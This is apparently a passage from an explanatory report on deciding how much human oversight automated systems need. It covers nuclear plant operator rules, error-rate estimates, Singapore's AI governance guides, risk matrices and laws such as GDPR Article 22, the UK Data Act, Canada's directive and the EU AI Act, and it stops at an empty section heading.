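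Operators respond to alarms less reliably when they have other work to do. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), which covers independent protection layers (IPLs) and initiating events (IEs), observes that most tasks in chemical plants are simple, but operators are nearly always busy with something else when an alarm sounds. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* also considers nuisance alarms, which sound when there is no need to act, and alarm floods, in which many alarms sound at once.

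*Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) applies such conditions to a plant that pumps liquid from large storage spheres to a vaporiser. Operators must switch to another sphere before the level falls too low. The plant inspected the ordinary level display and its alarm every year, but the analysts gave them no credit because the scenario began with an operator failing to act on that display. They provisionally accepted a second alarm, which used transmitters in the safety system and left operators more than 60 minutes to switch. They also recommended that the plant describe the response in a troubleshooting guide.

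### Automatic protection and operator response times in nuclear plants

US law requires the fastest protective actions in nuclear plants to be automatic. Criterion 20 in Appendix A to the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 50 requires a protection system that starts automatically and keeps the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable disturbances. The system must also detect accidents and start the safety equipment. According to the review plan of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor trip system automatically operates the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, so nobody has to approve the shutdown. Other industries also have rules that require automatic action.

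Because the automatic trip can fail, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment of a different design that automatically starts the emergency supply of cooling water to the steam generators. An operator can be a further backup. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the automatic trip at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed twice within four days in February 1983 because poorly maintained relays kept both trip breakers from opening. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

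For slower actions, designers have to establish whether an operator has enough time. The American standard for this is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its first edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets criteria for deciding whether an operator may start or adjust a safety system or the action must be automatic. The designer essentially compares the time before the plant would exceed a design limit with the time the operator needs to respond. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

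Operators need enough time to perform a safety action, but the standard also requires that a single wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements, as the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains. The NRC issued the notice because more plants were relying on operators in place of automatic systems, often without adequately considering human performance. Under NRC guidance, operators may always put a plant into a safe condition, but a plant cannot substitute manual action for the automatic protection of safety limits.

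When a plant proposes to rely on an operator for another task, the NRC typically reviews nine topics, including the conditions the operator would face, the route to the equipment, the information available in the control room, and the time needed to recover from a mistake.

A case at Salem Unit 2 shows what evidence the NRC expected. In a loss-of-coolant accident, operators would have to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran out. In 1996 the company changed the procedure, which gave them less time, and assumed 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak. The NRC found this unjustified for the worst case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the timed tests of the crews did not include the extra steps it would require. The analysis also left out plausible operator errors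 that would have delayed the switch.

Automatic protection does not remove the need for supervisors. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), a senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is operating, and a licensed operator must also be at the controls. The Code of Federal Regulations bars almost anyone without an operator's licence from manipulating the controls. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a breach at a plant running at power, where both reactor operators left the control room while a senior operator and three unlicensed trainees remained. The senior operator called one of the reactor operators back after a trainee realised that no licensed operator was supervising him.

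American law thus requires automatic action for the fastest events and supervision of the whole operation, and meeting one requirement doesn't exempt a plant from the other.

### What Part 53 changes for new reactors

The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, allows some reactors to depend much less on their operators. It took effect on 29 April 2026 as an alternative to the older licensing rules, which remain in force.

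Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" relies on people to help control accidents, and a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not. *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the test for the second class. The plant must meet the safety criteria without credit for any human action in an accident, which is equivalent to giving the operator no credit in a LOPA. Plausible human errors must not be able to disable its safety features, and equipment failures must not plausibly require anyone to operate those features by hand.

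These plants still need supervisors. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, and those operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Part 53 allows smaller staffs and some remote operational and maintenance work.

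The operators' licences also change. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), a general licence covers anyone whom a self-reliant plant employs in a job that may involve manipulating the controls, if they follow the rules. They must still complete NRC-approved training and examination programmes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) also requires the company to ensure that the plant continues to meet the self-reliant criteria.

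For plants that depend on operators, the company proposes the number and qualifications of staff and supports the proposal with human factors analysis, and the NRC decides whether to approve it. An analysis on Mondaq points out that the unusual staffing arrangements the NRC had considered for small or multi-reactor plants would have required exemptions under the older rules.

Part 53 also treats routine and exceptional actions differently. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows a plant to adjust its output to follow demand if an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with extra-cautious settings can immediately refuse an unsafe request. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each change in power. But if the company needs to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, a suitably licensed person has to approve the action first.

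On 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed a separate Part 57 for microreactors and other low-consequence designs, with comments due by 15 June (Pillsbury, 2026). According to the NRC's summary, Part 57 would permit off-site or autonomous operation, and according to Power Magazine, it could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet of reactors. Another NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies deviate from the general design criteria, including Criterion 20, without an exemption.

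### Where human error probabilities come from

Some of the human error probabilities in these calculations are little more than informed assumptions. In 1978 the NRC began to consider whether plants should automate more operator actions. NRC's *Item B-17* assumes that trained operators fail 1 time in 100 in the stressful period just after an accident begins and 1 time in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail 1 time in 10,000.

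On these figures, automation is up to 100 times as reliable as an operator. The staff assumed that operator error accounted for 40% of the plants' total risk. Yet the automation they considered would have reduced that total by less than 3%, at a cost of $72 million. Operators performed only a tenth of the early actions, and half of those would become automatic. Most of the later actions would remain manual.

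The staff called the uncertainties "very large" and said a more specific analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without requiring more automation, reasoning that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

The time criteria also had a weak basis. According to an early NRC report on operator response, the group drafting the standard knew it lacked adequate data but thought designers and regulators needed some guidance. Another NRC report describes tests of 24 groups of operators in ten simulator exercises. Most response times were within the draft limits, but they showed no systematic relation to the severity of the event, which the draft had used to set its margins.

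In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, recommended against using the 1994 edition of the standard to settle the automation issue, because the committee could not review the edition's technical basis. The NRC still drafted a guide in 1996 that endorsed that edition. In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the committee agreed with closing the issue but wrote that its concern about the standard remained.

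Plants can improve on general figures by running their own drills, and analysts adjust an error probability for conditions such as stress, workload and the time available. An error in the resulting estimate can still change the decision. In the reactor example, if the operator actually fails 3 times in 10, the first company's accident rate is 0.0003 a year, three times its limit. The second company's rate is 0.000015 a year even with its automatic trip, also over its limit.

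### Software with an unknown failure rate

The human error rates used in these calculations don't transfer well to people who oversee software such as AI agents. They describe trained operators who respond to a known alarm with a written procedure, perhaps once in several years. A clerk who approves payments sees hundreds a day, usually with no alarm to identify the wrong ones, so her error rate has to come from tests of her own work.

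LOPA also requires the frequency of the initiating event, which is even harder to estimate. If that event is an error by new software, there may be no reliable figure. IEC 61508 deals with software in safety systems largely by prescribing how engineers must specify, write and test it, with stricter requirements at higher integrity levels. Following these methods gives grounds for confidence but does not produce a measured failure rate.

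An organisation can still work backwards from its risk tolerance to the software failure rate it can accept. If software controls the cooling in the reactor example, and the operator, the relief valve and the trip are in place, the stricter company can tolerate up to one dangerous software failure every five years (0.00001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.2 a year). To show with 95% confidence that failures are no more frequent than this, it would need about 15 years of operation without one. Fifteen identical installations running under the same conditions could provide the same evidence in a year, but a substantial software update would make the earlier record less relevant.

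The rule about independence does carry over, so a clerk who checks payments only against a summary the software wrote should not count as a separate safeguard.

If the organisation can't establish a failure rate for the software, it can give the software no credit, as Part 53 does with the operators of self-reliant plants. The organisation then assumes that the software will at some point do the worst thing its permissions allow, and checks whether the remaining safeguards keep the loss tolerable. For the payment company, one such safeguard is a daily limit that the bank enforces and the software cannot change.

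## Published guides for choosing the level of human involvement

Many organisations have neither the figures to compare expected costs nor the failure rates that process engineers use. Regulators and researchers have written guides for them that use broad ratings, such as "low" or "high" harm. None of these guides is a law, although the guidelines for Singapore's banks set out what their regulator expects. If a guide settled the choice, two managers with the same system and the same facts would choose the same level of oversight.

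### Singapore's framework of 2020

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), is a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry that use AI at scale. PDPC presents its method as a way for an organisation to set its risk appetite (risk tolerance). The organisation first decides what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs this against the risks. It then chooses one of three levels of human involvement.

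PDPC's definitions of the first two levels, human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop, match approval and supervision. Its example of approval is a doctor who uses software to find possible diagnoses and then makes the final decision. The software has to give her enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weights. At the third level, human-out-of-the-loop, the AI has full control and nobody can override it, as when an online shop recommends products.

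PDPC's example of supervision is confusing because it is closer to approval. The example is a satnav that offers several routes and lets the driver change the settings during the trip. The satnav doesn't steer, so the driver chooses whether to follow each instruction. A company that worked from the example instead of the definition could easily misclassify its own system.

To choose a level, the organisation rates the probability and severity of harm to an individual or an organisation as low or high, which gives a matrix with four cells. The matrix doesn't assign a level to any cell, and PDPC's only worked example is an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves whether to buy, so PDPC suggests leaving people out of the loop whether such mistakes are common or rare. It gives no level for either high-severity cell, where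 an organisation most needs guidance.

The PDPC leaflet *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* partly fills this gap. It places the three levels on a single scale, with no human involvement where severity and probability are low, supervision in the middle, and approval where they are high. This works when severity and probability have similar ratings. But a forged £20,000 invoice that turns up once in 500 payments is severe and improbable, so one manager could put it in the middle of the scale and another at the top.

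For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or that the system shut down safely where human control isn't possible. Taking control is a form of supervision, so for severe harm the leaflet suggests approval while the framework suggests supervision. The two can be reconciled by considering how much time is available, because there is usually time for a doctor to approve a diagnosis but not for a person to approve each action of a moving vehicle.

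PDPC mentions time only in a footnote, which lists three further factors: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether people can reverse it or obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. PDPC describes approval there as unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. These factors can overturn the result of the matrix, but PDPC doesn't rank them. If a trade could cause severe and irreversible losses within milliseconds, the severity and irreversibility favour approval, but the speed rules it out. The company must then decide for itself whether to automate the trade, supervise it or avoid it.

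Some harms appear only across a whole group. PDPC gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make similar decisions at the same time, which makes the market more volatile. An approver who checked each recommendation might find nothing wrong with any of them, so someone also has to monitor their combined effect.

### How Grab and Suade Labs chose

The framework includes accounts of how companies made the choice. Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 830 people checking at all times. Grab judged that a poor allocation usually does little or no harm to life. It therefore left people out of the loop for individual trips but continually reviews how well the model performs. The decision depended on the low risk of harm as well as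 the volume, because if bad allocations often injured people, the same volume would be a reason not to automate them.

One product can need different levels of oversight for different tasks. Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce regulatory reports and analyse the effects of regulation. It chose approval for the software's recommendations because users need expert knowledge to interpret the results, and because a wrong recommendation could lead to costly breaches of the rules. It chose supervision for tuning the model. The model normally favours false positives over false negatives, but people can adjust it because some users said they preferred the opposite.

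Both choices fit the cost comparison for the payment company. Review would be very expensive for Grab and prevent little harm, while Suade's clients could lose a lot from an error. Still, PDPC selected these cases as illustrations and reports no error rates for either company. Both cases are also easy, because in each the main factors all point to the same level of human involvement.

### The guidelines for Singapore's banks

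On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, MAS expects the board and senior managers to set a clear risk appetite. The institution then assesses its uses of AI and applies controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the risk. If it can't bring the risks of another company's AI within its appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that service. Similarly, the payment company had to cap the size of payments because neither form of oversight met the board's limit.

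An assessment of each use of AI connects the board's risk appetite to the controls. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) announced a draft in which this assessment had three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* says MAS had used the same terms in earlier recommendations to banks. Impact covers the effects on customers, the bank and other stakeholders, and complexity concerns the AI model or system. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how involved people are.

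The final guidelines keep at least part of this approach. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions must consider how autonomous a system is and the consequences if it performs poorly. Basic policies, such as restrictions on entering client information, are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings. Lending decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls because they can greatly affect customers.

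Counting human involvement in the risk rating can make the argument for oversight circular. If an officer approves every loan, the bank relies less on the AI and the rating falls. The bank might then use the lower rating to justify removing the officer, even though the rating fell only because she was approving the loans. To avoid this, a bank can rate the inherent risk, before any safeguards, and use that rating to decide how much oversight the AI needs. It can then compare the residual risk, after safeguards, with the board's limit. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* notes that the draft covered both inherent and residual risk.

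The draft also expected banks to account for automation bias and decision fatigue when they design human oversight. An organization that follows a guide based only on the size of the risk can send thousands of decisions to an approver without asking how many errors she will catch.

Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to set up their governance and risk assessments, and until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on human oversight, according to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

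Guidance on AI agents is less settled. Singapore published a general framework for them in January 2026, and MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In July, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported that agents in areas such as wealth management could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task. Such a check could require human approval, or it could be an automatic test, such as whether a payment is below a spending limit, which would let the agent act without waiting for anyone.

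### A guide that assigns oversight by risk band

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, go further than PDPC by assigning a form of oversight to each band of risk. They adapt a matrix from an engineering standard on the credibility of computer models for medical devices. One axis is the AI's influence, meaning the weight of its output relative to other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which combines the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before the harm occurs.

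| Influence of the AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | Medium-high risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low-medium risk | Medium risk | Medium-high risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low-medium risk | Medium risk |

For the highest risks, they recommend "human-in-command", in which people keep primary authority and the AI only supports their decisions. They recommend approval for medium to medium-high risks and supervision for low to medium risks. Taken literally, this puts medium risk under both approval and supervision, so three of the nine cells have two recommendations.

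Including detectability improves on PDPC's matrix, since a supervisor can only stop an error she can see in time. But the paper merges detectability with severity and probability into one rating. A severe error that is easy to catch and a milder one that is almost invisible could both be rated "medium", although supervision would work much better for the first.

The paper's advice on autonomous vehicles shows most clearly the weakness of basing oversight on risk alone. Severe harm is a reason for more human control only when a person has time to use it. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or strict human authority for safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, so a driver would have to approve emergency braking in the moment before a crash. In the earlier example based on Inagaki and Sheridan's model, automatic braking prevented far more accidents than a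 warning to the driver.

### One consumer loan under three guides

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 online applications a day for loans of up to £10,000 and wants software to grant or refuse them without waiting for an officer.

Under PDPC's framework, the level of human involvement depends on how the bank rates the harm. One bank might reason that a rejected applicant can ask it to reconsider or borrow elsewhere, rate the severity as low, and leave people out of the loop. Another might think of a borrower who takes on a debt she can't repay, rate the severity as high, and find that the matrix gives no level. PDPC suggests that automatic approval of online travel insurance may be less risky than algorithmic trading for sophisticated investors, but this comparison doesn't show how risky loans are.

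MAS gives a firmer rating because it lists lending decisions as an example of a use with a high impact on customers. It also wants banks to pay particular attention to AI that might unfairly deny people a loan. But a bank could meet a demand for stronger controls either by having an officer approve each loan or by monitoring results more closely and checking a sample.

Kandikatla and Radeljić rate both influence and consequence as high in their bank loan example, so a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer considers circumstances the software may have missed, such as a recent change of job, and can stop using the AI if it proves to be biased. Elsewhere, they write that credit approvals typically need human-in-the-loop review. The two passages label the oversight differently, but in both an officer decides on each loan.

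| Guide | How it rates the loan | Oversight it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| PDPC | Low or high, depending on the bank's judgment | None if severity is low, unspecified if it is high |
| MAS | High impact on customers | Closer scrutiny and stronger controls, including human oversight |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | High risk | A loan officer decides on each application |

These differences greatly affect staffing costs. If an officer needs ten minutes for each application, the bank needs about 24 officers working seven hours a day to review every application, compared with none if it leaves people out of the loop.

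PDPC's matrix and the risk bands don't distinguish granting a loan from refusing one. A wrongly refused loan mainly harms the applicant, while the bank bears much of the loss from a loan it should have refused. The bank could let the software grant the clear cases and require an officer to approve every refusal. If the software proposes to refuse 300 applications a day, about seven officers could review them. The law may also require a person to take part in adverse decisions, and following a voluntary guide doesn't exempt the bank from that requirement. Some frameworks are themselves binding, such as the impact levels that Canada's government applies to automated decisions by its own departments.

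### What risk matrices get wrong and why organisations use them

Risk matrices are ordinal, meaning they rank risks without measuring how much they differ. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) argues that these matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

For example, suppose a company rates a probability above 10% a year as high and a loss above £10,000 as severe. A risk with an 11% chance of an £11,000 loss then has a high probability and a severe impact, while one with a 9% chance of a £1 million loss is severe but has a low probability. The company would probably give the first risk more human oversight, although its expected loss is £1,210 a year and the second's is £90,000. Such mistakes are especially likely when common errors are small and rare ones are large, as they often are with payments. A matrix with more cells reduces the problem, but two risks just either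 side of a boundary will still get different ratings.

Even a perfect ranking of risks isn't enough to choose between approval and supervision. In the payment example, supervision became cheaper once the supervisor caught more errors and recovered more of the money. The probability of harm and the size of the loss hadn't changed, so the payments would have stayed in the same cell of the matrix. PDPC's footnote fills part of this gap by adding reversibility and feasibility, but an organisation still needs to estimate how many errors its people will catch.

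The best argument for using a matrix is that it makes people state their reasons. PDPC advises organisations to document their risk assessments and review them periodically, partly so that they can answer challenges from individuals and regulators. If a bank has written down that it considers a wrongly refused loan a minor harm, a regulator or board member can dispute that assumption, which they might otherwise not know about.

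This argument supports writing the judgment down, but it gives little support for treating the resulting matrix cell as the answer. A company can keep the advantages of a matrix by defining its ratings in figures, such as "severe means a loss above £10,000", and calculating the expected loss for cases near a boundary. It should also record how much time a person would have to act and how many errors that person catches in tests.

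### Financial supervisors' doubts about human-in-the-loop

Some financial supervisors doubt that approving individual outputs is an adequate control. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. They want institutions that use generative AI to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before the technology arrived.

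The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 with banks and insurers, at which participants questioned whether human-in-the-loop oversight could work with AI agents. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do. These were the firms' opinions, not the Bank's, and firms that pay approvers have a financial reason to want fewer of them.

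Regulators still want human oversight. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wants firms to arrange human oversight and make senior managers personally responsible for AI systems before deploying them, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These positions don't contradict the officials' doubts, since a bank can oversee a process closely without approving every output.

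Organisations can also require approval for a system rather than for each of its actions. Mastercard, another company in PDPC's framework, scores proposed uses of AI for risk and refers high-risk ones to a council that includes its data, privacy and security chiefs. Low-risk projects go ahead without the council's review.

Responsibility for a whole process works best against errors that form a pattern. Suppose the bank's software starts refusing 30% of applicants from one district instead of 25%. An officer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice. A manager who looks at 2,000 applications from that district will see about 600 refusals where she expected 500, far more than chance would explain. But she sees them only after the bank has refused those people. Monthly totals also wouldn't help with a single large payment to a fraudster, because the money would be gone before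 anyone looked.

Making a manager accountable also doesn't ensure that she can control the system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that Britain's rules on the responsibility of senior managers don't fully address AI tools that make decisions on their own, though it considers good management information and continuous monitoring essential. A manager responsible for the bank's entire lending process still has to decide which loan refusals should wait for an officer's review.

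## Laws that require a human decision before an automated one takes effect

If the law requires a person to make certain loan refusals, a bank must comply whatever its own risk rating. Laws differ in what triggers this requirement, who must make the decision, and what that person must do to meet the requirement. Some require a person to approve the decision before it takes effect, while others require only that a person review it afterwards.

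### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Payments to supplier companies mostly fall outside the article because it protects individuals.

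In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle. It applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article is worded as a "right". A bank therefore can't refuse applicants automatically and wait to see who complains.

Under three exceptions, an organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide these rights too. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data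 about health or ethnic origin.

An officer has to take part before the bank refuses the loan unless one of these exceptions applies, in which case the software can refuse it at once and an officer looks at the case only if the applicant asks. A bank with 1,000 applications a day might argue that it can't make loan contracts without automation. That argument is weaker if, as in the earlier example, about seven officers could review all 300 proposed refusals.

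### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

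The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. In those circumstances the score played a determining role, even though the lender, a separate company, formally refused the loan.

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection that would leave applicants unable to get an explanation of their score from either SCHUFA or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision and so would not have to explain its scoring. The bank would generally be unable to explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

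An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an officer at the end of the process. If the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score may already count as the decision, in which case the company that produces it needs to qualify for one of the article's exceptions. The German court had serious doubts about whether Germany's law on scoring provided such an exception, since that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

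The judgment gives no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If loan officers lent to 2 of every 300 applicants with low scores, they would appear to rely strongly on the score, but if they lent to 90, its role would be much harder to classify. Even lending to only 2 wouldn't prove that the officers were careless, because they might have studied each case and agreed with an accurate score.

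Regulators have tried to define what a person must do for a decision not to count as solely automated. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The authority's own guidance, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A loan officer who sees only the algorithm's score could not meet that standard.

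### The United Kingdom's looser rules

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

A British lender can now refuse loans automatically without showing that automation is necessary, getting the applicant's consent or finding a law that authorises it. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data. A life insurer that uses health records to reject applicants automatically needs either their explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial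 public interest. Organisations also can't automate significant decisions if they process the data under "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance.

The change helps most where a delay would be harmful. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of software that freezes a bank account over suspected fraud. This can be a significant decision, since the customer may be unable to pay the rent. But if the bank had to wait for an employee to approve the freeze, a fraudster could empty the account first. The new rules let the bank freeze the account immediately and require it to offer a human review afterwards.

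These laws also apply where there is plenty of time, as with most loans. The Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except where sensitive data were used, the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The charity also thought the bill missed an opportunity to clarify the safeguards.

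Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no "meaningful human involvement" went into making it. The ICO's draft lists what such involvement requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

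Under guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision is solely automated unless a person reviews it before the organisation applies it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO also rejects spot checks, since the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, so the decision is not solely automated.

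On this reading, supervision with a veto window counts as a human decision only if somebody reviews every case before the window closes. Suppose the bank's software sends out each refusal after four hours unless an officer stops it, and the officers have time to review only 240 of the day's 300 refusals. The other 60 are solely automated, so the bank has to provide the safeguards for them.

The definition gives organisations a reason to overstate how much their reviewers do. If the bank can show that officers were meaningfully involved in all 300 refusals, the new safeguards don't apply, and the applicants lose the specific right to ask for human intervention.

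The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. A veto window gives a person that opportunity even if nobody uses it, so an arrangement that fails the ICO's test for a bank could pass this one.

Parts of the British regime may still change. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the ICO's final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when human involvement is or isn't meaningful.

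### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government bases the requirement for a human decision on the decision's impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal policy, not an act of parliament, but it binds most federal departments. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether people can reverse them. The table shows the levels as they stood before the government amended the directive in June 2025.

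| Level | Likely impact | Typical duration and reversibility | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | The software | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and likely reversible | The software | No special approval |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
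| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person can intervene. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the 2025 amendments as improving transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. It mentions no change to who makes the final decision.

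Canada's directive avoids a weakness of the GDPR, which lets an organisation avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the decision process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer. A department that leaves the final decision to an officer must still assess the system, test it for bias and monitor its results.

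Unlike Singapore's matrix, the directive also gives a definite answer at every level. However, it assigns the level to the whole system, not to each case. Suppose a department rates a system for small emergency grants at level II because most applicants can manage for a few weeks without the money. The software may then refuse everyone who doesn't qualify, including an applicant who will lose her home without the grant. A person would see her case only if she appealed or the department had built in a way to flag it.

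### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, which include assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Salgado-Criado, 2025, *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*).

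Under the AI Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds that overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements generally don't include human approval of each output, so a company can comply through supervision if its people can intervene in practice.

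The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as automatic passport gates.

The word "separately" matters because, as with two approvers of a payment, the second check adds less if it isn't independent of the first.

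The requirement for two people to check a match does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the main users of such systems, so this exception could remove the double check from many of the cases where a false match would be most serious, such as those where a person may be detained at a border.

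The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies exactly who the overseer should be. Salgado-Criado sees some advantage in this flexibility, since companies can set operating limits to suit each application.

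The AI Act doesn't replace the GDPR. A European bank could meet Article 14 of the AI Act by giving a supervisor good displays, training and a stop button. But if its software refused loans without an officer's involvement, the bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Rules that cover only adverse decisions

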